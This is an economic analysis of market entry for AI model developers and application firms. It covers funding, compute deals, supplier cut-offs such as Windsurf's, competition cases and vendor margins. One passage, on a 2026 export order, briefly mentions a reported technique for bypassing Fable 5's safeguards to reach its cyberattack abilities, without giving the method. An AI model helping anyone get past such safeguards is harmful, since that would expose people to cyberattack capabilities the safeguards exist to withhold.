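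Much of the money comes from other technology companies. Gambacorta and Shreeti cite an estimate that big technology companies supplied nearly 67% of the capital that generative AI firms raised in 2023, compared with 33% for AI firms in general. KPMG's *Global VC investment reaches US$560.4 billion at mid-year* (2026) puts corporate venture capital at $149.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That would be about 65% of all venture investment in the quarter, but such totals usually include the full amount of any round that a corporate investor joined.

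Venture investment fell to $170.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). Venture statistics will probably become a worse measure of upstream funding as the leading companies go public. Anthropic's share sale in November raised more than all the companies in Crunchbase's foundational category did in 2025.

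### Researchers who left to start their own laboratory

New model developers that raise large sums most often have founders who have already built models elsewhere. Mistral's three founders came from Meta and Google DeepMind. They raised €105 million in June 2023, within two months of starting the company, and released their first model that September. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, led Mistral's €1.7 billion round in 2025.

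Later founders raised much more. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, before it had released a model. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief, raised about $2 billion in Thinking Machines Lab's first round that summer. David Silver, a former DeepMind researcher, founded Ineffable Intelligence in Britain. NeuronFeed's *Global startup investment hits record $510B in H1 2026* lists it among seven frontier laboratories that each raised at least $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

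At MiniMax's 2025 spending rate, Humans&'s $480 million would last about 14 months and Thinking Machines' $2 billion would last nearly five years. At Anthropic's, the $2 billion would last about eleven weeks.

Raising money also doesn't mean that a company supplies a model. Thinking Machines' first product was Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models that other companies had trained. The BIS definition counts this service as upstream, but a company can offer it without having its own foundation model. Funding data would have recorded Thinking Machines as a large upstream entrant whether or not it had one.

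### Computing in exchange for shares

In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud supplier and agreed to train models on Amazon's chips. OpenAI had a similar arrangement with Microsoft from 2019. Asoni and colleagues argue that such a deal can be cheaper than ordinary finance, because a developer that gets computing at cost can do more with the same sum than one that pays market prices.

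Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a developer, which spends it all renting that company's chips. At $2 an hour, the developer gets 500 million chip-hours. If each hour costs the cloud company $1.20 to provide, it has spent $600 million on shares worth $1 billion. If it charges the developer $1.20 an hour, the developer gets 833 million hours. Either way, the two companies share $400 million that the cloud company would have earned as profit if an outside investor had supplied the money.

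The saving disappears if the cloud company could have rented the same chips to someone else at $2, which it usually could during a shortage. In that case, the company may be investing to win a large customer and a user for its own chips. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $100 billion of Amazon's cloud services over eight years.

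This route has mattered more for keeping companies at the frontier than for letting new ones in. OpenAI and Anthropic were established developers when they signed these deals. Microsoft invested only €15 million in Mistral in 2024, alongside an agreement to offer Mistral's models on its cloud.

### Open weights from China

DeepSeek began in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for its own research before the United States restricted their export in October 2022. DeepSeek therefore had chips, and an owner willing to wait for returns, before it had customers. It raised $7.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to KPMG. Two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and StepFun, also raised billion-dollar rounds that quarter, according to NeuronFeed.

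A Chinese developer that releases its model's weights gives up some revenue, because other companies can host the model and keep what customers pay. In return, it gains users who would never have sent their data to an unknown Chinese supplier. Those users and hosting companies also provide the chips for inference, which helps a developer that can't freely buy Nvidia's best products. A good open-weight model also advertises the developer to investors and researchers.

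Private investment figures leave out a lot of the money that funds Chinese AI developers. Oninvest's *Who will be out of work*, which summarises Stanford's AI Index, reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. American companies released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, a much smaller gap. The same report estimates that state funds have put about $184 billion into Chinese AI companies since 2000, and companies such as Alibaba pay for their models themselves.

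### Governments as backers

Governments elsewhere also want a domestic model developer. S&P Global (2026) lists Canada, the United Arab Emirates, France and Saudi Arabia among those offering subsidies, partnerships or investment, and describes India's $1.25 billion programme for local datasets and models.

Under that programme, the Indian government chose the start-up Sarvam AI in April 2025 to build a national language model and promised it about 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for six months. That is roughly 17.5 million chip-hours, about six times what DeepSeek used for V3's final training run. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $35 million. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models, the larger with 105 billion parameters. The Canadian government promised Cohere, a developer that sells mainly to businesses, up to C$240 million in 2024 to help pay for computing. Cohere had already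 raised $500 million that year at a valuation of $5.5 billion, according to the OECD.

This is enough to train a capable model but not to stay near the frontier. India's whole five-year programme, which also pays for data and public computing, costs about 2% of what Anthropic raised in one round in spring 2026. State support works better when a developer also has other customers or investors. Mistral, for example, has France's public investment bank among its shareholders, but private investors supplied most of its money.

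### Smaller models and single fields

A developer that works in one field can avoid most of these costs. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, started in 2022 and raised only $2 million before releasing its first product in January 2023. Speech models are much smaller than general language models, and customers such as audiobook publishers were willing to pay for them almost immediately. James reports that audio is now the fastest-growing part of generative AI funding, with very large investments in ElevenLabs and the music generator Suno.

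Others are betting that general-purpose models can be smaller. Sara Hooker, who had led research at Cohere, raised $50 million for Adaption Labs in early 2026, as Fortune reported. At the rate MiniMax spent money in 2025, that would last about six weeks, so the company needs a much cheaper approach to succeed. France's LightOn, which develops language models for companies, went public in 2024 at a valuation of only about €50 million.

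Specialists are good evidence that upstream entry can be cheap, but they are hard to classify as only upstream or only downstream. ElevenLabs trains its own models but also sells finished voice tools to the public, and many of its customers would call it an application company.

### The developers that stopped

The exits are as informative as the entries. Several well-funded companies set out to train their own foundation models and gave up in 2024.

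| Company | Approximate sum raised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | $1.5 billion | Microsoft hired most of the staff in March 2024 and paid a reported $650 million, mostly to license the technology |
| Adept | $415 million | Amazon hired the founders and licensed the technology in June 2024 |
| Character.AI | $190 million | Google hired back the founders in August 2024 and paid a reported $2.7 billion; the company began to rely more on other developers' models |
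| Aleph Alpha | Over $500 million announced, including grants and orders | Turned in 2024 to software that helps businesses and governments use models, including other developers' |

Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have meant focusing heavily on raising money for models. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said a European language model was not enough of a business by itself. In China, Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI stopped training very large models around the start of 2025 and began building business products, many of them on DeepSeek's models.

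Inflection's investors reportedly got back slightly more than they had put in, and Google paid many times what Character.AI had raised. In these two exits, part of the cost of entry was not "sunk", as economists use the term, because a rival was willing to buy the team even after the company had failed to make its model profitable. An investor who expects such a sale can back a riskier laboratory. These sales also mean that some entry leaves the largest companies with more of the expertise than before.

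Statistics on takeovers can miss this. Asoni and colleagues count 88 acquisitions by Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia between 2015 and 2025, most of them of application firms. In a deal like Inflection's, the company survives legally, so it would not normally appear in such a count. (Three of the paper's four authors have advised technology companies on competition cases, including Microsoft over its hiring from Inflection.)

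### What the entrants paid

The newcomers that lasted had money and chips before they had much revenue, and most had people who had trained large models before. Mistral raised money on its founders' reputations, a hedge fund financed DeepSeek, and Elon Musk backed xAI. Inflection had the same advantages but didn't last. One of its founders had co-founded DeepMind, and it raised more than Mistral had by mid-2024.

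The difference may be who would pay for the next model. Inflection's chatbot was free and brought in little revenue, so the company needed investors to agree to another, larger round. Mistral sold to businesses, and the owners of DeepSeek and xAI could continue without anyone else's agreement. This explanation fits the cases, but they are few, and Safe Superintelligence has raised a lot of money without a product. The comparison also leaves out people who failed to raise any money, who would probably show more clearly how much reputation matters.

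Asoni and colleagues conclude that the market for models is still open to newcomers. They note that many developers had matched GPT-4 by late 2024, and that AI models lack the features that helped a few companies dominate search and social media. A chatbot doesn't become much more useful as more people use it, and since developers charge for their models, a newcomer can compete on price. In their survey of 323 business leaders and other professionals, about 80% of the organisations that used generative AI used more than one model, so a new developer needn't persuade a customer to drop its old supplier. But only 0.5% of the people invited, all from the mailing list of a Harvard institute on digital technology, completed the survey.

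Upstream is clearly open to new model developers, but chip fabrication is nearly closed. None of the four manufacturers that Asoni and colleagues name (Intel, Samsung, SMIC and TSMC) is new. For models, the cost of entry depends on what the newcomer wants to sell. ElevenLabs, which began in a single field, started with $2 million. A general-purpose developer that stays some months behind the leaders needs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Inflection and Adept show that spending this much for a year or two is not enough.

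Entering at the frontier costs far more. Of the five developers that Epoch AI lists with very large computing fleets, only xAI, now called SpaceXAI, started after ChatGPT's release. It raised $5.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Star's *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025), and another $20 billion two quarters later. James reports that SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought it for $250 billion shortly before SpaceX's stock-market listing in June 2026.

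## Can downstream entrants last?

About 95% of the AI-native start-ups that Bena and colleagues classified rely on another company's model for at least part of their product. That company can raise its price, cut the start-up off or sell a competing product. The start-up also competes with every other firm that can rent the same model, including large companies that already have the customers it wants.

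Suppliers are known to have cut off only a few firms so far, and most application firms can change models fairly easily. Thin margins and established competitors are probably more common threats, although most of these firms are too young for anyone to know how many will survive.

### When it pays to squeeze a customer

A model developer can raise its price until customers find it worthwhile to leave. The vendor of the contract-review tool pays OpenAI about $1.14 million for a million ten-step reviews a year, and Anthropic sells a comparable model at the same list price. If moving to Anthropic takes $100,000 of engineers' time, the vendor would recover that within a year if OpenAI raised its price by 9%. The vendor can reuse its test leases without paying lawyers to grade them again. But if no other model could do the work, OpenAI could raise the price until the vendor had almost no profit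 left.

Steep price rises for an existing model are rare but do happen. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from preview to general release in June 2025, it doubled the input price to 30 cents per million tokens. It also replaced two output prices with a single price of $2.50, which was lower than the old price with reasoning on but about four times the old price with reasoning off.

A supplier can also withdraw a model. This is often routine, as when OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025 after three months' notice. Customers have a harder time noticing when a supplier keeps selling a model but limits what it will do. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic secretly restricted Claude Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, then dropped the policy after researchers and developers complained.

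Selling a rival product, or forward integration, brings in the profit that the vendor used to make. But if the developer also cuts the vendor off, it loses the fees the vendor was paying. Suppose the developer earns *u* from each of the vendor's customers while it supplies the vendor, and would earn *R* from each one it served directly. If a share *d* of them would switch to the developer's own product, cutting the vendor off pays when

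*d* × *R* > *u*

If *u* is $5 a month and *R* is $20, more than a quarter of the customers would have to switch. The others would stay with the vendor, which would move to another developer's model.

A shortage of chips changes this calculation because the developer may be able to sell the same computing to someone else for the same profit. If it can, it loses no profit on that computing by dropping the vendor, and even a few new customers make doing so worthwhile. But other vendors will notice and may start to test a second supplier.

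### How control upstream could discourage innovation

Azoulay and colleagues argue that concentrated control of foundation models "might well dim the incentives to innovate" in the industries that use them. They ask how much a model's owner should be able to charge those who build on it, and whether the owner should be able to use their fine-tuning data.

In the simplified version of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's argument, a vendor's effort *T* on a model of quality *z* earns *zT* and costs *T*²/2. If the model's owner takes a share *t* of the vendor's revenue, the vendor's most profitable level of effort falls from *z* to (1 − *t*)*z*, and its profit falls from *z*²/2 to (1 − *t*)²*z*²/2.

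The owner's income is *t*(1 − *t*)*z*², which is highest when the fee rate *t* is one half. Compared with no fee, the vendor then puts in half the effort and makes a quarter of the profit, and the two companies together earn 25% less. Founders whose fixed costs exceed the reduced profit never start a firm.

The problem is worse if the model developer can set the fee after the vendor has built its product. The vendor has already put in the effort, so the developer can take nearly all the revenue without reducing that effort. A vendor that expects this won't build the product, and then neither company earns anything. A developer with market power therefore has a reason to promise stable terms, but vendors have a reason to doubt promises that it can revoke.

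Competition between developers limits *t*, so the argument holds only if there are few good models. Azoulay and colleagues support it with historical parallels, but nobody seems to have measured the effect in AI. The fall in API prices and the large number of new application firms suggest that suppliers have not yet taken enough to stop people from entering. This is weak evidence about innovation, though, because a founder can enter with a cheap product and still avoid a five-year project that a supplier could copy.

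Azoulay and colleagues saw one hope in a "rogue" technology giant that gives away a good model because it makes money elsewhere. Their candidate was Meta, though they doubted that its openness would last. In April 2026, Meta released its Muse Spark model without the weights. Chinese developers have since taken over much of that role, and Nvidia may join them. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Nvidia is reportedly developing open models to compete with Anthropic. Its motive is that cheaper models should increase demand for its chips.

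### Windsurf, Cursor and the developers' own coding tools

Model developers have moved downstream most aggressively in coding. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released coding agents that compete with tools running on their models. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the annual recurring revenue of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, at $2.5 billion and growing.

Windsurf, a start-up with a competing tool, lost nearly all its direct capacity for the Claude 3 models in June 2025. Anthropic gave it less than a week's notice, according to Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (Cognition, 2025). Cognition, another coding start-up, bought Windsurf a month later. Windsurf found some Claude capacity at other providers, but not enough. It removed direct access for users on free plans and trials, let them connect their own Anthropic accounts instead, and cut its price for Google's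 Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

Anthropic said it cut Windsurf's access to Claude because OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf for $3 billion. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," said Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity, which would have meant that Anthropic lost less by dropping a customer.

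Anthropic had already withheld direct access to Claude 4 from Windsurf at the model's launch in May, while giving it to Cursor, Cognition's Devin and other coding tools, The American Bazaar reported. The OpenAI deal then fell through, Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf on 14 July, and by 16 July all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The timing supports Anthropic's explanation, because Anthropic would have had little reason to resume supplying Windsurf under a new owner if it had mainly wanted to protect Claude Code from competition.

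OpenAI's break with Cursor over distillation is a clearer case of a supplier benefiting downstream. IDC (2026), a research firm, judges that OpenAI strengthened Codex, its own coding agent, by removing a leading alternative way to use its models. Anthropic continued to supply Cursor, which kept Claude available to Cursor's users. IDC adds that SpaceX now has more reason to pair Cursor with its Grok models.

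Anthropic's accounts help explain why it kept supplying a competitor. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each brought in 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $540 million each. Press reports that year had named Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding tool, as its largest customers. But in the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue and the top five together made up about a quarter, so Anthropic would lose a smaller share of its revenue by dropping any one of them.

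Developers have also begun to sell tools for other professions. In January 2026 Anthropic released a legal add-on for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The add-on could review contracts, so a vendor whose contract-review tool runs on Anthropic's models now competes with its supplier. The following week, shares in Thomson Reuters fell by about 16% in a day. Investors were guessing about future competition, so the fall doesn't measure how many lawyers have changed tools.

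### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A supplier may also have to withdraw a model against its will. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

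Officials were worried about a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards and reaching the cyberattack abilities of Mythos, its underlying model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and would also work on models the order did not cover. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after talks between the company and the department. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called this a "fragile truce".

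Anthropic restored access on its own platforms the next day. Customers who bought the models through cloud companies had to wait longer, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, and some users found the restored model more restricted.

The order against Fable 5 was probably an inconvenience for most vendors. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, and Fable 5 was so new that few products could have depended on it. A similar order against a model that had been on sale for a year would do more harm.

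The order also revealed a risk that is greater for foreign firms. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, a start-up in Berlin would have lost access to the model, while a competitor in Boston would have kept it for at least its American staff and users. A European vendor can protect itself against a commercial dispute by renting models from two American developers, but an export order could cover both.

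### Switching, hosting and training a model of one's own

The cheapest defence is to make the product work with several suppliers' models. The vendor writes its software so that it can change the model by changing a setting, then runs its test leases on each candidate. Many large customers already use several models, though they may not be able to swap them within the same task. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* cites a survey by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz in which 81% of enterprises used three or more families of models in 2026. A company may have one family for coding, another for customer service and a third because it came with Microsoft Office.

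PitchBook expects a lead on benchmarks to halve within 6 to 12 months, but argues that switching costs last much longer. Its example is Claude Code, which customers have built into their compliance procedures and their systems for testing and releasing software. The argument applies to finished tools rather than to API access. A vendor that rents Claude through the API can replace it without making its users change tools, whereas a company whose engineers work in Claude Code would have to retrain them and get a new tool approved. Moving downstream therefore gives model developers a hold on customers that they don't get from selling tokens.

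Open-weight models offer stronger protection. Once a vendor has downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back, and any hosting company with enough chips can run them, subject to the licence. The vendor only needs to be able to switch to such a model. It doesn't have to host the model itself, which saves money only at very high volumes. A good open-weight model also limits what OpenAI can charge vendors that never use one, though not for tasks that only the newest closed models can handle.

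Some application firms have trained their own models, which economists call backward integration. Cursor released a coding model called Composer in October 2025 and later built a new version on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which spared it the most expensive stage of training. Cursor also had a huge record of which suggestions programmers accept, which few vendors have. Windsurf had released its own coding models in May 2025, shortly before it lost access to Claude.

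Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, had worked with OpenAI on a model trained on case law. By May 2025, general models from several developers were beating Harvey's earlier system on its own legal tests. Harvey began to offer Anthropic's and Google's models alongside OpenAI's instead of putting more effort into training. This looks like the better choice for most application firms, since a specialised model can lose its advantage when the next general model is released.

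A downstream firm that trains its own model to depend less on its suppliers may also provoke them into cutting off access it still needs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using their models' output to develop competing ones. A vendor that trains on years of its users' conversations may have a lot of that output in its data. OpenAI's dispute with Cursor was about distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

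### Suppliers can lose customers too

Vendors are safer because they can leave a developer, but that freedom makes the developer's revenue uncertain. Kahn reported from Anthropic's prospectus that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay by usage. At the end of June, its customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future purchases. That equals four months of revenue at the first-half rate, and just over 1% of what Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers.

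Some customers had already begun to complain about the cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted one who said that some open models were as good and cost less, and noted that Anthropic was especially exposed because so much of its business comes from companies. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to customers' dislike of several recent Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, though a seasonal dip may have contributed. If Mowshowitz is right, usage moves between developers within months.

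Cutting off a vendor also has limited effect, because the vendor may still be able to get the developer's models through resellers. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to McEachran, and resellers of this kind supplied part of Windsurf's replacement capacity. A developer could tell its resellers to refuse the vendor, but that would be more public and would need their cooperation.

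Anthropic has responded by offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. The discount raises a vendor's margin, but the vendor gives up the ability to leave, which was its best protection against a price rise. It also takes on part of the developer's risk. A vendor whose own customers can cancel monthly would still owe the minimum if they cancelled.

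### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities have looked mainly at partnerships between cloud companies and model developers, and have said much less about how developers treat the firms that pay to use their models.

| Date | Authority | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Microsoft and Mistral | Not a merger under UK rules |
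| September 2024 | CMA | Microsoft's hiring from Inflection | A merger, but cleared |
| September 2024 | CMA | Amazon and Anthropic | Outside the CMA's merger powers |
| November 2024 | CMA | Alphabet and Anthropic | Not a merger under UK rules |
| January 2025 | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Microsoft, Amazon and Google's deals with OpenAI and Anthropic | Staff report, no enforcement |
| March 2025 | CMA | Microsoft and OpenAI | Not a merger under UK rules |
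| December 2025 | Italian competition authority | Meta's ban on rival chatbots in WhatsApp | Ordered Meta to suspend the ban during the investigation |

The CMA decided its OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic cases on whether a merger had taken place, so those decisions don't establish that the partnerships are harmless. It did consider the effect on competition in the Inflection case. It accepted that hiring a team and licensing its technology could amount to a merger, but concluded that Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

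FTC staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about developers' finances and technology. The same concern applies to a developer's own customers, because the developer can see which of their uses are growing fastest and, at least in principle, can use this to decide what to build next.

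The WhatsApp case is closer to a small entrant's situation. Meta changed its terms to bar other companies from offering general-purpose chatbots through WhatsApp's business service from January 2026, while its own Meta AI stayed in the app. The European Commission also opened a case. A chatbot start-up can replace its model more easily than it can replace an app with more than two billion users, so depending on that app for customers may be more serious than depending on a model supplier.

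None of these authorities seems to have ordered a model developer to restore a customer's access. Such an order is unlikely because American companies are generally free to choose whom they deal with, and in the EU a refusal to supply is normally unlawful only if the supplier is dominant and the input is close to indispensable. A start-up that Anthropic has dropped would struggle to show either, because OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers also sell capable models.

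Azoulay and colleagues prefer lighter measures, such as common standards that would let an application work with several foundation models. These standards would make it easier for application vendors to switch models and give model developers more reason to compete for them. Azoulay and colleagues also caution that adding competitors doesn't always increase innovation, because profits can fall too low to pay for research.

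### Large adopters first, smaller ones later

Even with a reliable supplier, a new firm has to compete with older ones that can use the same models. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) model this competition in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* and predict that AI first helps large firms gain market share and later lets smaller ones take some of it back. The paper, from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, is still marked as an incomplete draft.

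Adopting AI has fixed costs, such as retraining staff and reorganising work. Suppose it costs $100,000 a year and saves 5% of running costs. A firm with running costs of $10 million a year would save $500,000, so it adopts. A firm with running costs of $1 million would save only $50,000, so it doesn't. The large firm can then lower its prices and take customers from the small one. If AI improves enough to save 15%, the small firm would save $150,000, so it adopts too.

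Cheaper AI therefore has two opposing effects. Large firms that already use it buy more and grow, while some smaller firms start to use it and win customers back. When AI is expensive, few firms can justify the fixed cost, so the large ones gain more. As the price falls, more of the remaining firms adopt it, and eventually their gains outweigh those of the large firms. In the calibrated model, the market share of the top tenth of firms peaks when about 15% of firms have adopted AI. A fall in the fixed cost has a similar effect.

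Market share and profit margins don't always move together. In the model, customers are less sensitive to price when they buy from a larger firm. If *q* is a firm's output relative to the market's, a 1% price rise costs it about

7.21 × *q*^(−0.24)

per cent of its sales. An average firm, with *q* equal to 1, charges 16% more than the cost of producing one more unit. One that is five times as large charges 26% more. When AI itself gets cheaper, its users' costs fall and the average markup rises, even after large firms have begun to lose market share. When the fixed cost of adoption falls, the average markup eventually falls too. Renting a model through an API does some of both, so the paper gives no clear prediction for prices.

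The American data fit the story loosely. Firooz and colleagues measured AI use by the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, in industries where this share grew by one standard deviation more, the leading firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more. Between 2019 and 2025 the difference was 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the link between AI and concentration disappeared but did not reverse. The sales figures also come from publicly listed companies, which include almost no start-ups.

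The paper concludes that further adoption should reduce concentration in the United States, because about 18% of firms already use AI. But its calibrated model puts current adoption at 15.2% rather than 18%. That is almost exactly where concentration peaks, so a small change in assumptions could put the economy on either side of the peak. Surveys also disagree widely about adoption, and some that the paper cites put it at 70% or more.

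In the paper's model, downstream "entry" means that an existing firm starts to use AI. The number of ordinary firms is fixed, and none of them closes. The most productive firms adopt first, so at 15% adoption the next adopter is still in the top fifth by productivity. It could be a regional chain of accountants, but not a new two-person practice. Suppliers in the model also never cut off their customers or compete with them. The model gives a reason to expect medium-sized firms to catch up, but it is little help in predicting whether a firm founded last year will last.

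Firooz and colleagues tested the most obvious objection, that large firms have more data. In their model, concentration still rises and then falls when firms can use their own data to improve the AI they rent. But the model leaves out that an established company already has the customers and their trust, which is probably the advantage that matters most to a software start-up.

### Margins, closures and sales

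Application firms keep less of their revenue than conventional software companies, which typically have gross margins of 70–80%, meaning that they spend 20–30 cents of each dollar of sales on delivering the product. The venture firm Bessemer, in *The State of AI 2025*, found average margins of about 25% among the fastest-growing AI start-ups it studied and about 60% among a group that grew more steadily. It picked both groups for their success, so typical start-ups may do worse.

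A rise in model prices hurts a vendor much more when its margin is low. If model fees are its only direct cost, a 10% rise in those fees cuts its gross profit by 7% at a 60% margin and by 30% at a 25% margin. Margins can also change quickly without any price rise, because agents use more tokens as they take on longer tasks. The gross margin of Replit, whose agent builds software for people who can't program, swung between −14% and 36% during 2025, according to The Information.

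Vendors can pass the cost on, though customers may resent it. In June 2025 Cursor replaced its monthly allowance of 500 requests with $20 of usage at the developers' API prices. Some users used it up in days, and Cursor apologised and offered refunds for unexpected charges. It kept the new system and still grew fast, passing $1 billion in annualised revenue that November. A vendor can evidently have high revenue and weak margins for some time if investors are willing to cover the shortfall.

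No reliable survival rate exists yet for AI application firms. About half of all new American businesses close within five years, and no firm founded since ChatGPT's release is that old. Start-ups from the early years of cloud computing failed slightly more often than others, which is a reason to expect many closures among AI application firms, but the cloud start-ups did not have to compete with their own supplier.

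Jasper used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write marketing copy. Investors valued it at $1.5 billion in October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released a free chatbot that could do much of the same work. By September 2023, Jasper had laid off staff and reportedly cut its own valuation by a fifth. It survived by turning to the marketing departments of large companies, which wanted brand controls and approval steps that a general chatbot lacked.

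Larger companies buy many successful application firms. ServiceNow agreed in 2025 to pay $2.85 billion for Moveworks, whose assistant answers employees' questions, and Workday paid about $1.1 billion for Sana, which makes a similar product. Both start-ups were founded in 2016 and had built up customers before ChatGPT came out, so their sale prices are a poor guide to what later entrants can expect.

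Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Cognition then bought the rest of the company, including a business with $82 million in annual recurring revenue. In statistics on company survival, Windsurf would count as the loss of an independent firm, although its investors made a large profit and its product stayed on sale.

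Companies that acquire downstream entrants often have customers or data that the entrants lack. Casetext, a legal research company founded in 2013, got early access to GPT-4 and used it to build an assistant that could review contracts. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext in 2023 for $650 million. It then began to sell the assistant to lawyers who already paid for Westlaw, the database it had refused to license to Ross Intelligence.
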